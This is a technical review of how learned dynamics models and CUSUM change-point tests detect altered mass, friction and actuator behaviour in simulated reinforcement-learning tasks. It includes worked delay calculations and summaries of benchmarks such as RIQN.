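# How well learned dynamics models detect changes in friction, mass and actuators

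## What is changed, what is scored and how detection is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to choose actions by trial and error, usually in a simulator. The agent learns behaviour that fits the simulator's physics. If the physics later change because a joint wears, a load makes the body heavier or a motor weakens, the agent keeps choosing actions as before and may do badly without any sign that something is wrong. One way to detect such changes is to use a dynamics model (also called a forward model), a learned function that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and often the action. A detector compares the predictions with what happens and raises an alarm when they fail. In simulation, an experimenter can set the size and timing of a change exactly, and so can measure how large it must be before the detector reacts and how long the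 alarm takes.

### The agent and two example tasks

In Gymnasium, a library of simulated tasks, the agent receives an observation and selects an action, the environment produces a reward and the next observation, and this repeats until the episode ends (Farama Foundation, *Basic Usage*). The *state* is everything about the simulated body that affects what happens next, mainly its positions and velocities. The *observation* is the measurement of the state that the agent receives. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action from an observation. The *transition function* maps a state and an action to the next state, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, or to a probability distribution over next states if the transition is random. The *return* is the total reward of an episode.

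The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page lists CartPole as a "classic control" task. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and the agent tries to keep it upright by pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. The agent observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Every step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed (200 in the older version), so the best possible return is 500.

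HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional running robot with nine body parts. According to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page, an action consists of six torques between −1 and 1, one for each driven joint, and the 17-number observation contains eight positions and nine velocities. The reward at each step is the forward speed minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques. Every episode runs for the full 1,000 steps of 0.05 seconds each.

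### What an experimenter alters

The policy and the detector both train in the unaltered, or *nominal*, environment. In a typical test, the policy starts in that environment, the experimenter alters something at a chosen step, the *onset*, and the same policy continues to the end of the episode. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) uses five such alterations: one to body mass, three to the action, and an outside force on one body part, such as the pole or the robot's front foot. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) includes a stuck actuator and a scaling of the state's movement from step to step. CartPole's track has no friction, but the documentation of MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind HalfCheetah, describes several kinds, including torsional and rolling friction at contacts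 and dry friction in joints.

| Change | What happens in the simulator | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass | A constant multiplies the mass of every body part | Physical parameter |
| Contact friction | The grip between foot and ground rises or falls | Physical parameter |
| Outside force | A constant force pushes on one body part | Forces on the body |
| Actuator gain | A constant multiplies the action | Action |
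| Actuator offset | A constant adds to the action | Action |
| Actuator noise | Random noise adds to the action at each step | Action |
| Stuck actuator | A held action replaces the commanded one on some or all steps | Action |
| Dynamics scaling | A constant multiplies the difference between successive states | State increment |

Some of these changes can look identical to a detector. The acceleration of a cart on a frictionless track, without its pole, is force divided by mass, so 10% more mass cuts the speed that one push adds by about 9%, and a motor at 91% of its strength does the same. No detector that receives only states and actions could tell the two apart. Contact friction, by contrast, limits how hard a foot can push along the ground before it slips. A modest loss of grip therefore matters mainly on time steps when a foot on the ground is close to slipping, and other transitions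 change little.

Mittag and colleagues present dynamics scaling as a simulation of an abrupt change in effective mass, friction or actuator gain. But scaling makes a body coasting at a steady speed cover more distance per step, whereas a change in mass would not affect that distance. A detector's good result on scaled increments is therefore a poor guide to what percentage increase in mass it would notice.

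### Altered dynamics and altered observations

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes where a disturbance can enter the loop between agent and environment. It can corrupt the observation, so that the policy acts on a false reading. It can corrupt the action, so that the simulator executes $D(a)$ when the policy commanded $a$. It can also change the environment's transition function, for instance through mass, gravity, wind or friction.

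Haider and colleagues, by contrast, count an altered action as altered dynamics. This is correct if the detector receives the commanded action $a$. When the simulator executes $D(a)$, the next state is $f(s, D(a))$, so the transition function with respect to $a$ becomes $f'(s,a) = f(s, D(a))$. With a weak motor, for example, the same command moves the body less. A detector that received the executed action instead would detect no change, because $f$ itself is unchanged. Mittag and colleagues log the commanded action in the record that the detector reads and store the executed one separately.

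Corrupting an observation does not change $f$. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) calls such faults sensory anomalies and reserves the term semantic anomalies for changes in the dynamics. In practice, the effects overlap somewhat. The policy reacts to the false reading, which changes the body's path too, as *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) points out, and a model that works from readings will also mispredict them. But the effects differ greatly in size. A sensor that drops to zero can change a reading by its whole value in one step, whereas extra mass can change a velocity only by the effect of slightly different acceleration over 0.05 seconds. A high score on sensor faults is therefore weak evidence that a detector is sensitive to friction or mass.

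### How a detector is made

Haider and colleagues give the general recipe in its plainest form:

1. Train a policy and freeze it.
2. Let it run in the nominal environment and record every transition: state, action, next state.
3. Fit the dynamics model to most of the records and hold the rest back.
4. Score the held-back transitions and choose a threshold from those scores.
5. In use, predict the next state at every step, let the agent act, score the observed transition, and raise an alarm if the score reaches the threshold.

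The *score* is a number that rises as a transition looks less like nominal ones. The method needs no examples of faults, but it ties the model to one policy, because the model learns little beyond the states that policy visits.

There is less agreement on how to set a threshold from the held-back scores. Haider and colleagues, who recorded 50 episodes and held back five, tried the mean of the scores, the maximum, and one and a half times the maximum. A threshold at the mean flags many clean steps by construction. A threshold at the maximum flags none of the steps used to set it, but it tends to rise as clean data are added, because each new step may have an unusually high score. Mittag and colleagues instead use a high percentile of the clean scores for most of their detectors.

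The simplest score is the *one-step error*, the distance between the predicted next state $\hat s_{t+1}$ and the observed one:

$$e_t = \lVert s_{t+1} - \hat s_{t+1} \rVert .$$

Haider and colleagues calculate the distance by averaging the squared differences over the state's features, while Danesh and Fern use absolute differences, which give less weight to a single large error.

A model can make a large error even when nothing has changed. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the system itself. If the nominal motors are noisy, even the best possible model will be slightly wrong every time. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more data would reduce it. It arises, for example, when the robot reaches a posture that the nominal runs never contained. A model can express aleatoric uncertainty by predicting a distribution instead of a single value.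 Some models predict a Gaussian, with a mean and a variance for each feature. Others predict *quantiles*. The 0.9 quantile of the next pole angle is the value that the angle will stay below nine times out of ten. A network learns it from a loss that penalizes guessing too low nine times as much as guessing too high by the same amount. A network that can return any quantile can also generate random samples of the next observation by picking the quantile at random. The recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN) of 2021 samples this way.

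For the epistemic kind the usual device is an *ensemble*, several models with different starting weights or resampled data. Where data were plentiful the members agree, and elsewhere they tend to scatter. Mittag and colleagues write *ensemble disagreement* for $M$ members as

$$z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \lVert \hat s^{(m)}_{t+1} - \bar s_{t+1} \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\bar s_{t+1}$ is the average of the members' predictions. The observed next state appears nowhere in this formula. If the robot's mass doubles while it stands in a familiar posture and issues a familiar command, the disagreement on that step is exactly what it would have been without the change. It can rise only later, once the new physics have carried the robot somewhere unfamiliar. An ensemble can also supply a one-step error, as in the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) of 2023, and then this limitation falls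 away.

### Measures of detection

The experimenter knows when the change begins, so each step is labeled clean or changed. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen changed step scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose three clean steps score 1, 2 and 3, and two changed steps score 2.5 and 4. The changed step scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

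Values below 0.5 also occur. Haider and colleagues found them in Cartpole and in Pusher, a robot-arm task, when the disturbance was slight, because most of their comparison methods scored the robot's first movements into position higher than the altered phase. Mittag and colleagues guard against this with a *matched-time comparison*. They make a second, clean run from the same random seed and compare the changed steps with clean steps from the same stretch of the episode. Score drift that is the same in every episode then does not improve the result.

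Every step after onset is labelled as changed, even if no foot is near slipping and the transition is the same as it was before the change. Such steps limit the AUROC however good the model is. Nasvytis and colleagues raise a more practical objection, that the AUROC doesn't provide a decision rule. An operator who knows only that the AUROC is 0.9 doesn't know at which score to stop the robot.

Once a threshold is set, the *false-alarm rate* can be measured per step or per episode. Danesh and Fern count the share of clean steps on which an alarm sounds. Nasvytis and colleagues count the share of clean episodes that contain any alarm, and set their threshold to keep that share at 1%. If alarms on different steps were independent, a rate of 0.1% per step would produce at least one false alarm in 63% of clean 1,000-step HalfCheetah episodes. Real alarms tend to cluster, which lowers the figure,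 but a small rate per step can still mean a false alarm in many episodes. Statisticians often use a third measure, the average run length, which is the mean number of steps before a false alarm when nothing ever changes. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, define the false-alarm rate as its reciprocal.

*Detection delay* is the number of steps from onset to the first alarm. If there is no alarm, the delay is undefined, so studies assign a value. Mittag and colleagues record a miss at the last step of the episode, which gives a delay of about 333 steps because their onset is at step 166 of 500. Nasvytis and colleagues use the full episode length. The mean delay therefore combines late detections with misses. If misses are assigned a delay of 200 steps, a detector that reacts after 5 steps in half the episodes and misses the rest has a mean delay of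 102.5, close to that of a detector that always reacts after about 100 steps. Reporting the share of misses distinguishes the two. A short delay also means little without the false-alarm rate, since a detector that is always in alarm has zero delay.

### Adding up small signs: CUSUM

A threshold on single scores ignores every step but the latest. A fault that raises all the scores a little, and none of them past the threshold, can go unnoticed to the end of the episode. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total instead. In the form that Mittag and colleagues use, with the total starting at zero,

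$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k),$$

where $e_t$ is the score, $\nu$ its mean on nominal data and $k$ a small allowance called the slack. The alarm sounds when $g_t$ passes a threshold $b$.

Suppose $\nu = 1$, $k = 0.5$ and $b = 2$, so each step adds the score minus 1.5, and the change begins at step 4.

| Step | Condition | Score | Score − 1.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clean | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0 |
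| 2 | clean | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | clean | 1.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | changed | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 | changed | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 6 | changed | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.2: alarm |

The alarm comes two steps after onset. If the highest held-back score had been 2.5, a single-score threshold at that level would have missed all three changed steps. Lowering $b$ to 1 would trigger the alarm earlier, at step 5, and lowering it to 0.25 would cause a false alarm at step 2.

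In the classical version, described by Xie and colleagues, each step adds the logarithm of a ratio, the new value's probability under the post-change distribution divided by its probability under the pre-change distribution. This logarithm is negative on average before the change and positive after it, so the total stays near zero and then climbs. The formula requires the post-change distribution, which is unknown for an unforeseen fault, so the detectors here use the excess score instead. The slack $k$ then pulls the total down. With $k = 0$, clean scores would fall above and below their mean equally, and chance runs of high scores could carry the total well away from zero. The slack also makes the detectors less sensitive. The less the mean score rises, the longer the total takes to reach $b$, and a rise smaller than $k$ may not get it there within an episode.

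### A difference, an alarm, and an alarm in time

The AUROC measures whether the score differs after a change. A good AUROC is comparatively easy to achieve because it needs no threshold and uses every step to the end of the episode, including those after the robot has gone off course. Triggering an alarm is harder, because a score that is higher on average may still never cross a threshold high enough to avoid false alarms in clean episodes.

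It also matters whether the alarm fires before the return has suffered. Danesh and Fern made warning before "disasters" a main aim of their tests, so they left out changes that make the policy fall or crash soon after onset. How early the alarm must fire depends on the task. In CartPole, each step earns 1 until the pole falls, so the reward doesn't drop beforehand, and an alarm is in time if it precedes the fall. In HalfCheetah, the reward can drop from the first slower stride, so the alarm has to be judged by how much return has been lost by the time it fires.

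Haider and colleagues note that the dynamics can in theory change drastically while the reward stays the same. For example, a CartPole policy that balances a heavier pole for all 500 steps still earns a return of 500. An alarm in that episode correctly signals the change in physics, even though the policy did not need the alarm to complete the task.

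## How the size of a change sets the delay: change-point tests up to 2021

A detector may notice within a few steps that a robot's mass has doubled, but need most of an episode to notice a 10% increase. Statisticians worked out how the delay depends on the size of the change decades before anyone trained a neural network to predict a robot's next state. Their results give the shortest delay that any detector can achieve, under assumptions that a learned model only partly meets.

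### The delay formula

Page proposed the CUSUM test in 1954 without proving that it was optimal. Gary Lorden published the first optimality result in 1971. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, he was also the first to pose the problem in minimax form, which judges a test by its worst case. In this form, the best test is the one with the shortest mean delay when the onset and the data before it are as unfavourable as possible, among all tests whose mean time between false alarms is at least $\gamma$ steps. Lorden showed that CUSUM approaches this optimum as $\gamma$ grows, and in 1986 George Moustakides proved that it is exactly optimal for every $\gamma$ above 1. *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) recounts this history.

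Both proofs concern the classical version of the test, which adds the log-likelihood ratio at each step. Let $f_0$ be the distribution of the observations before the change and $f_1$ the distribution after it. Once the change has happened, the average of the added term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D(f_1\|f_0) = \int f_1(x)\,\log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\,dx .$$

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they separate, so it measures how much evidence of the change an average step carries. For large $\gamma$ the mean delay is then

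$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log \gamma}{D(f_1\|f_0)} .$$

A threshold of $\log\gamma$ keeps false alarms at least $\gamma$ steps apart on average. After the change, the running total climbs by $D$ per step, so it takes about $\log\gamma / D$ steps to reach the threshold. Xie and colleagues also give the converse, due to Tze Leung Lai, that no test can have a delay below this ratio as false alarms become rarer. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of $\gamma$, moving from one false alarm per thousand steps to one per million only doubles it.

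The proofs assume that the observations are independent, that they follow one distribution before the change and another after it, and that the test's designer knows both distributions.

### A worked example: the heavier cart

In a hypothetical example, a motor pushes a frictionless 1 kg cart with 10 N on every 0.02 s step. Each push adds $F\Delta t/m = 10 \times 0.02 / 1 = 0.2$ m/s to the cart's velocity. A model trained on this cart predicts the next velocity as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, and its actual prediction errors are Gaussian and independent.

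If the mass rises by 10%, each push adds $0.2/1.1 = 0.182$ m/s, which is 0.018 m/s less than predicted. Dividing this difference by the standard deviation gives a shift of $\delta = 0.36$. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation, the divergence is $D = \delta^2/2$, here 0.066. With one false alarm per 10,000 steps, the formula gives a delay of $\log(10{,}000)/D = 9.21/0.066 \approx 139$ steps.

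The same shift determines the AUROC. The best score for a single step is the signed shortfall, the predicted velocity minus the observed one. In units of the standard deviation, the difference between a changed step's score and a clean step's score is Gaussian with mean $\delta$ and variance 2. The AUROC, the probability that the changed step scores higher, is therefore $\Phi(\delta/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

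| Mass rise | Shortfall per step (m/s) | $\delta$ | $D$ | AUROC | $\log\gamma / D$ (steps) | Corrected delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.00078 | 0.51 | 11,700 | 1,900 |
| 10% | 0.018 | 0.36 | 0.066 | 0.60 | 139 | 83 |
| 100% | 0.100 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.92 | 5 | 4 to 5 |

The figure of 11,700 steps cannot be right, because the alarm sounds after 10,000 steps on average even if nothing changes, and extra mass can only make it sound sooner. The formula holds in the limit where false alarms become ever rarer while the change stays the same size, and a 1% rise is far from that limit. Moustakides and colleagues computed the delays numerically for Gaussian shifts. At one false alarm per 10,000 steps, the delay was 5,637 steps for a shift of 0.01 standard deviations, 605 for 0.1, 49 for 0.5 and 15 for 1. The simple formula gives about 184,000, 1,842, 74 and 18. A more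 accurate approximation treats the running total as a continuous random process. The delay is then $(u - 1 + e^{-u})/D$, where $u$ is the solution of $e^u - u - 1 = \gamma D$. This approximation matches all four computed delays to within 2%, and we use it for the last column of the table.

A small rise in mass causes a nearly proportional shift, and $D$ contains the square of the shift. Halving the change therefore leaves about a quarter of the evidence per step. The delay grows with the inverse square of the change, but only while it is far below the interval between false alarms. In the computed values, reducing the shift from 1 standard deviation to 0.5 multiplies the delay by 3.3, but reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the delay by 9 instead of 100, because the delay is approaching the false-alarm interval. At a shift of 0.01, a true alarm comes after 5,637 steps and a false one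 after 10,000, so an operator learns very little from an alarm.

On the illustrative cart, even a test built for exactly a 3% rise in mass takes about 490 steps on average to detect it. For comparison, a CartPole episode lasts at most 500 steps.

These delays are averages, and single runs vary widely around them. Xie and colleagues plot one run in which the mean shifts by 0.1 standard deviations and a CUSUM with a threshold of 2 raises the alarm after 60 steps. For the same shift and a threshold of about 2, the tables of Moustakides and colleagues list one false alarm per 1,000 steps and a worst-case mean delay of 243 steps, about four times the delay in the plotted run.

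The calculation divides the shift by the standard deviation, so a more accurate model shortens the delay as much as a larger change does. Halving the standard deviation to 0.025 m/s cuts the delay for a 10% rise from 83 steps to 26.

Discarding the sign of the error also lengthens the delay. The usual one-step error does this because it is a distance, so it treats a cart that is too slow the same as one that is too fast. If $p$ is the AUROC of the signed score, the AUROC of the unsigned one is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which gives 0.50, 0.52 and 0.86 for the three mass rises. For small shifts, the divergence falls from $\delta^2/2$ to about $\delta^4/4$, so the delay grows with the inverse fourth power of the change. A 10% rise then takes roughly 700 steps to detect instead of 83. An AUROC barely above 0.5 on a mild change in mass may therefore be due as much to the choice of score as to a poor dynamics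 model.

### Different faults, the same evidence

A motor at 91% of its strength has the same effect on a detector as 10% more mass, so the middle row of the table also applies to the weakened motor. Telling the two faults apart requires a force that does not pass through the motor, such as a wind of known strength. When the wind pushes the cart, a heavier cart gains less speed than the model predicts, while a cart with a weakened motor gains the predicted speed.

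The evidence also depends on the agent's actions. On a step without a push, the heavy cart and the normal one both coast at constant speed, so $D$ is zero. Halving the push to 5 N halves the shortfall and cuts the evidence to a quarter. If the policy pushes on only one step in four, the average $D$ falls to a quarter, and the delay in detecting a 10% rise in mass grows from 83 to about 250 steps.

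A change in friction can be even harder to detect, because it shows only when something slides or is close to slipping. If the friction coefficient between a block and the floor rises by 10% from 0.5, the block loses an extra 0.0098 m/s per step while it slides. With the same model error as before, that is a shift of about 0.2 standard deviations. If the block slides on one step in twenty and the other steps carry no evidence, the average $D$ is about 0.001 and the delay is about 1,700 steps, close to the delay for 1% extra mass on the cart. With a gait that hardly ever slips, a much larger change in friction could go undetected for as long as the gait continues.

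### Choosing actions that reveal the change

Sontakke, Iota and colleagues (2021) observe in *GalilAI* that an agent can overlook a shift in its environment if its policy never exercises the part that shifted. Their method lets the agent experiment, searching for actions that reveal the difference.

The agent trains in many versions of an environment in which only one factor varies, such as the mass of a block. At test time, a new mass should therefore count as normal, while a change in a factor that was fixed during training should trigger an alarm. The motivating example is the confusion just described, in which a robot fails to lift a block either because the block is heavy, which training covered, or because an actuator is broken, which it did not.

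The agent first interacts with the test environment, summarizes it with a learned representation and collects the training environments whose representations are close to it. For the block that will not move, these are environments with heavy blocks. The agent then searches for a sequence of actions that splits the resulting trajectories into two groups, with a wide gap between the groups and a small spread within each. If the test environment ends up alone in its group, the method classifies it as out of distribution. For example, waving a finger in the air separates a heavy block from a damaged actuator, because the finger moves normally in the first case and badly in the second. The method could not separate the two faults on the frictionless cart, because every push gives the same result for both.

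Sontakke and colleagues ran each combination of settings with 10 random seeds. In CausalWorld, a PyBullet simulation of a three-fingered robot, they varied the mass or size of a block during training. They then changed another physical parameter, such as the block's mass or the damping of the actuators, or the rate at which the robot perceives its surroundings. The method raised no false alarms in these experiments. It detected every change in perception rate, but it detected changes in mass and damping reliably only when the new value was far enough from the training value.

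The MuJoCo experiments used three walking robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. In the test for changed mass, ground friction varied during training, so it was a factor to ignore. Detection was accurate for large changes in mass, but poor for HalfCheetah and Hopper at 0.8 and 1.2 times the normal mass. Some of the learned behaviours make physical sense. One agent tested its mass by doing headstands without moving horizontally, which kept ground friction from affecting the result.

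For comparison, Sontakke and colleagues fitted ensembles of probabilistic networks to the training and test environments and computed the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions. They report that this method had low accuracy and many false alarms. The comparison is not quite fair to dynamics models, because the threshold was the mean divergence over the first few seeds, and values from the same distribution would exceed that mean about half the time.

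GalilAI's result applies to a whole environment, so there is no onset within an episode from which to measure a delay. Its experiments also interrupt the task. While a robot does a headstand instead of running, for example, the agent earns little return. Even with actions chosen to reveal changes, a 20% change in mass was hard to detect, so a policy pursuing its task is unlikely to reveal it more clearly by chance.

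### A CUSUM over learned models

Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection*, combined the classical change-point test with learned dynamics models. Their agent meets a series of *contexts*, each with its own dynamics and reward, and has to notice every switch and choose a suitable policy. Until it notices a switch, it loses the difference between the return it would have got from the right policy and the return it gets from the old one.

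For each context, the method trains an ensemble of five networks, each of which predicts a Gaussian over the next state and reward from the current state and action. The method then merges the five predictions into one Gaussian. Its mean is the average of the five means, and its variance is the average of the five variances plus the variance of the means. The combined variance is therefore larger where the networks disagree, so a prediction error there counts for less.

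At each step the method compares every known context $k$ with the one it believes to be current, $z$, and updates a running total:

$$W_k \leftarrow \max\!\left(0,\; W_k + \log\frac{p_k(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)}{p_z(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)}\right).$$

When one of the totals passes a threshold $h$, the agent switches to that context's model and policy. For a fault that has occurred before, this is close to the classical test but uses learned distributions instead of the true ones. Alegre and colleagues take the false-alarm guarantee from Lorden's theory. Choosing $h = |\log\alpha|$ keeps the false-alarm rate per step below $\alpha$, and their $h = 100$ for HalfCheetah corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about $10^{-43}$.

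An unforeseen fault has no model yet, so there is no $p_k$ to put in the numerator. The method substitutes a Gaussian centred $\delta$ standard deviations away from the value just observed, with $\delta = 2$ for HalfCheetah. Alegre and colleagues describe $\delta$ as the smallest change worth detecting. If $z_i$ is the error in feature $i$ divided by its predicted standard deviation, and there are $d$ features, the amount added at each step works out as

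$$\tfrac12\left(\sum_{i=1}^{d} z_i^2 - d\,\delta^2\right).$$

On clean data from a well-calibrated model, the squared standardized errors average 1, and the total can climb only if their average exceeds $\delta^2 = 4$. HalfCheetah has 17 observed features and the reward, so $d = 18$ and the total falls by 27 on an average clean step. Before evidence accumulates, a fault that disturbs all the features must shift each by more than about 1.7 standard deviations, and a fault that disturbs only one must shift it by more than 7. Waiting longer does not help detect smaller shifts. On the illustrative cart, the same rule would never build up evidence of a 10% mass rise, because the mass would have to rise by about 76% before the total began to climb.

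Alegre and colleagues tested large changes. In HalfCheetah, simulated in MuJoCo, they reversed the sign of the torque at a joint or disabled a joint (a change to the action), applied a horizontal wind against the direction of travel (an outside force), or changed the target speed (a change to the reward alone). In a second environment, a particle in a maze, they moved the walls or the goal. They did not vary mass or friction, or test any one change at several sizes.

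Based on a plot, they report that the totals crossed the threshold "only a few steps after a context change", but they give no table of delays. In a harder test, after initial training, the context changed every 25 steps, and the agent's cumulative reward stayed close to that of an oracle that had the best policy for every context and detected each change at once. This is good evidence of short delays for these contexts, since a delay of even ten steps would have left the agent with the wrong policy for much of the run. But it doesn't show how fast the method detects a fault that was absent from training.

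The method did not detect the wind as a new context and kept using the model for normal conditions, as the formula above would suggest for a mild force. Alegre and colleagues explain that the wind changed the transitions too little to matter and that one policy did well with and without it. They also found no significant loss of reward in the long run, so missing the change did little harm. The statistic does not ensure this, however, because it is computed from prediction errors and does not account for how much they reduce return.

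The alternative is to monitor the return. *Model-Free Non-Stationarity Detection and Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (Canonaco, Restelli and Roveri, 2020) runs a CUSUM over statistical tests that compare returns from different stages of learning, and is designed to ignore changes that leave performance intact. The experiments added a gradually growing offset to the velocity part of the state in two control tasks, Pendulum and Mountain Car. In 50 runs per setting there were no false alarms and no misses, but the mean delay was 3.7 to 4.8 learning iterations of 100 episodes each. For Pendulum, with 200 steps per episode, that is between 75,000 and 95,000 steps. A model that predicts each transition can respond much sooner, which is the main reason to accept its false alarms about harmless changes.

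### Where learned models break the assumptions

The worked example gave the cart random errors of 0.05 m/s. A simulator such as MuJoCo normally computes the same next state whenever it is given the same state and action, so most of the error comes from the learned model. With a perfect model, a 1% change in mass would be visible on the first push. The smallest change a detector can find in such a simulator therefore depends largely on how well its model fits.

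Errors of this kind are correlated from step to step, because a model that mispredicts one posture will mispredict the similar posture on the next step, usually in the same direction. Suppose successive errors on the cart have a correlation of 0.5 and the standard deviation stays at 0.05 m/s. A lasting shift then provides only a third as much evidence per step, and the delay for a 10% mass increase goes from 83 to about 200 steps, even for a test designed to account for the correlation. A test that ignores the correlation keeps its short delay but raises false alarms far more often than once in 10,000 steps.

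The distribution before the change is also an estimate. Alegre and colleagues acknowledge this and start detection only after a warm-up period, which ends when the ensemble's members agree well enough. But the members can agree and still predict the wrong variances. If the model's standard deviations were half the true ones, the squared standardized errors on clean HalfCheetah data would average 4, and the "new context" total would no longer tend to drift downward. Random variation alone would then push it past 100 within roughly a hundred steps, although the nominal guarantee is one false alarm in $10^{43}$. The guarantee also doesn't strictly apply to this statistic, because the statistic's numerator changes with each observation and so is not the likelihood under any fixed alternative.

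The designer of a CUSUM test has to guess the size of the change in advance. On the cart, a test tuned to a 10% mass increase subtracts a slack of half the expected shift at each step, so its total climbs on average only if the mass increases by more than about 4.8%. Tuning the test to a smaller change helps it detect smaller increases but slows its response to large ones.

More recent theory puts a price on such mismatches. Cooper and Meyn (2024), in *Quickest Change Detection Using Mismatched CUSUM*, a paper they revised in August 2026, analyse a CUSUM whose increments are not the true log-likelihood ratio. They weigh delay against how many steps too early a false alarm comes, a slightly different criterion from Lorden's. The evidence per step, $D(\mu_1\|\mu_0)$ for data that follow $\mu_0$ before the change and $\mu_1$ after it, then shrinks to

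$$D(\mu_1\|\mu_0) - D(\mu_1\|\check\mu_0),$$

where $\check\mu_0$ describes what clean data look like in the rare stretches that cause a false alarm. With the true ratio, those stretches look just like a real change and the second term is zero. With a poorly chosen score they look different, and the difference lengthens the delay. The unsigned error on the cart is a case in point, since large errors in either direction can trigger a false alarm, whereas extra mass produces a shortfall only.

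## 2021: recurrent quantile networks and the first benchmarks

Alegre and colleagues ran a CUSUM over learned models in 2021. The same year, Danesh and Fern published a set of test environments for detecting changed dynamics and a detector, the recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN). RIQN raised its alarm an average of 3 to 7 steps after the dynamics changed, while the cart's test in the worked example took 83 steps to detect a 10% rise in mass. But RIQN gave false alarms on about one clean step in ten, and the cart's test allowed only one in 10,000.

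### Seven environments, four changes in the dynamics

Two of the environments, CartPole and Acrobot, are classic control tasks. In Acrobot, the agent has to swing up a two-link pendulum. LunarLander, in which a spacecraft fires its engines to land, runs on the Box2D physics engine. HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2D and the four-legged Ant run on PyBullet, so results for them may not carry over to the MuJoCo robots of the same names.

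Danesh and Fern trained one policy per environment and recorded 10,000 nominal runs of it. They then recorded 1,000 runs for each of eight changes. Each change starts at a random step and lasts until the end of the run. Four of the changes are sensor faults: added noise, a reading stuck at zero, a reading multiplied by a constant, and slow drift. The other four alter the dynamics by adding wind from the left, adding wind from the right, changing gravity, or changing the agent's own components. All four dynamics changes lowered the average return in every environment.

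| Environment | Gravity (nominal 9.8) | Wind setting | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 10 to 11 | 66% | length 0.5 to 2, mass 0.5 to 2 |
| CartPole | 9 to 11 | 66% | length 0 to 2, mass 0 to 1 |
| LunarLander | 9 to 10 | 50% | main engine 10 to 15, side engine 0 to 1 |
| Ant | 9.8 to 10.5 | 33% | motor power 1.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 9.8 to 10.5 | 33% | motor power 0.6 |
| Hopper | 9.8 to 10.5 | 33% | motor power 0.65 |
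| Walker2D | 9.8 to 10.5 | 33% | motor power 0.35 |

The wind is implemented as a change to the action. In the three environments with discrete actions, it turns a share of the actions in one direction into "do nothing" and strengthens actions in the other direction. In the PyBullet robots, it adds a constant to the action, which makes it an actuator offset.

The changes vary widely in size. Gravity in the PyBullet robots rises by 7% at most, while CartPole's pole can grow to four times its default length, which *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) gives as 0.5 in the simulator's units. Danesh and Fern report the altered power of the robots' motors but not the nominal power, so the loss of strength is unclear. None of the changes involves friction, and mass changes only in Acrobot and CartPole.

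### How RIQN predicts and scores

RIQN adapts a network designed in 2018 for predicting returns. It uses a separate network for each feature of the observation. Each network takes in the observations so far and a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and predicts the $\tau$-quantile of its feature's next value. It stores information from earlier steps in a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a layer of 64 cells. Learned gates set how much of each cell's value the next observation overwrites.

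The training loss is the quantile Huber loss. If $u$ is the observed value minus the predicted one, then

$$L_\tau(u) = \bigl|\tau - \mathbf{1}[u<0]\bigr|\;\rho_\kappa(u), \qquad \rho_\kappa(u) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 u^2 & |u| \le \kappa \\ \kappa\left(|u| - \tfrac12\kappa\right) & |u| > \kappa. \end{cases}$$

The first factor produces the unequal penalties for guessing too low and too high. The second factor is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so a few extreme values cannot dominate training.

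To predict more than one step ahead, the network uses its own samples as inputs in place of observations, so its errors can build up. Danesh and Fern therefore trained it with *scheduled sampling*, which mixes true observations and the network's own predictions in the training inputs.

RIQN does not receive the action, but it can infer it if the policy always responds to an observation in the same way. In effect, it models the policy and the physics together. On the illustrative cart, this would be a handicap near the point where the policy switches from pushing left to pushing right. A model that predicts the wrong push is off by 0.4 m/s, over twenty times the 0.018 m/s change in velocity caused by 10% extra mass. A quantile network can at least spread its samples over both outcomes. According to Nasvytis and colleagues, PEDM, which does receive the action, later outperformed other detectors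 on nearly all of a new set of altered dynamics.

Danesh and Fern trained five such models with different starting weights and settings, and drew eight samples from each. The score is the mean distance between these 40 samples and the actual observation $o_t$:

$$A_t = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{i=1}^{40} \bigl\lVert o_t - \hat o_t^{(i)} \bigr\rVert_1 ,$$

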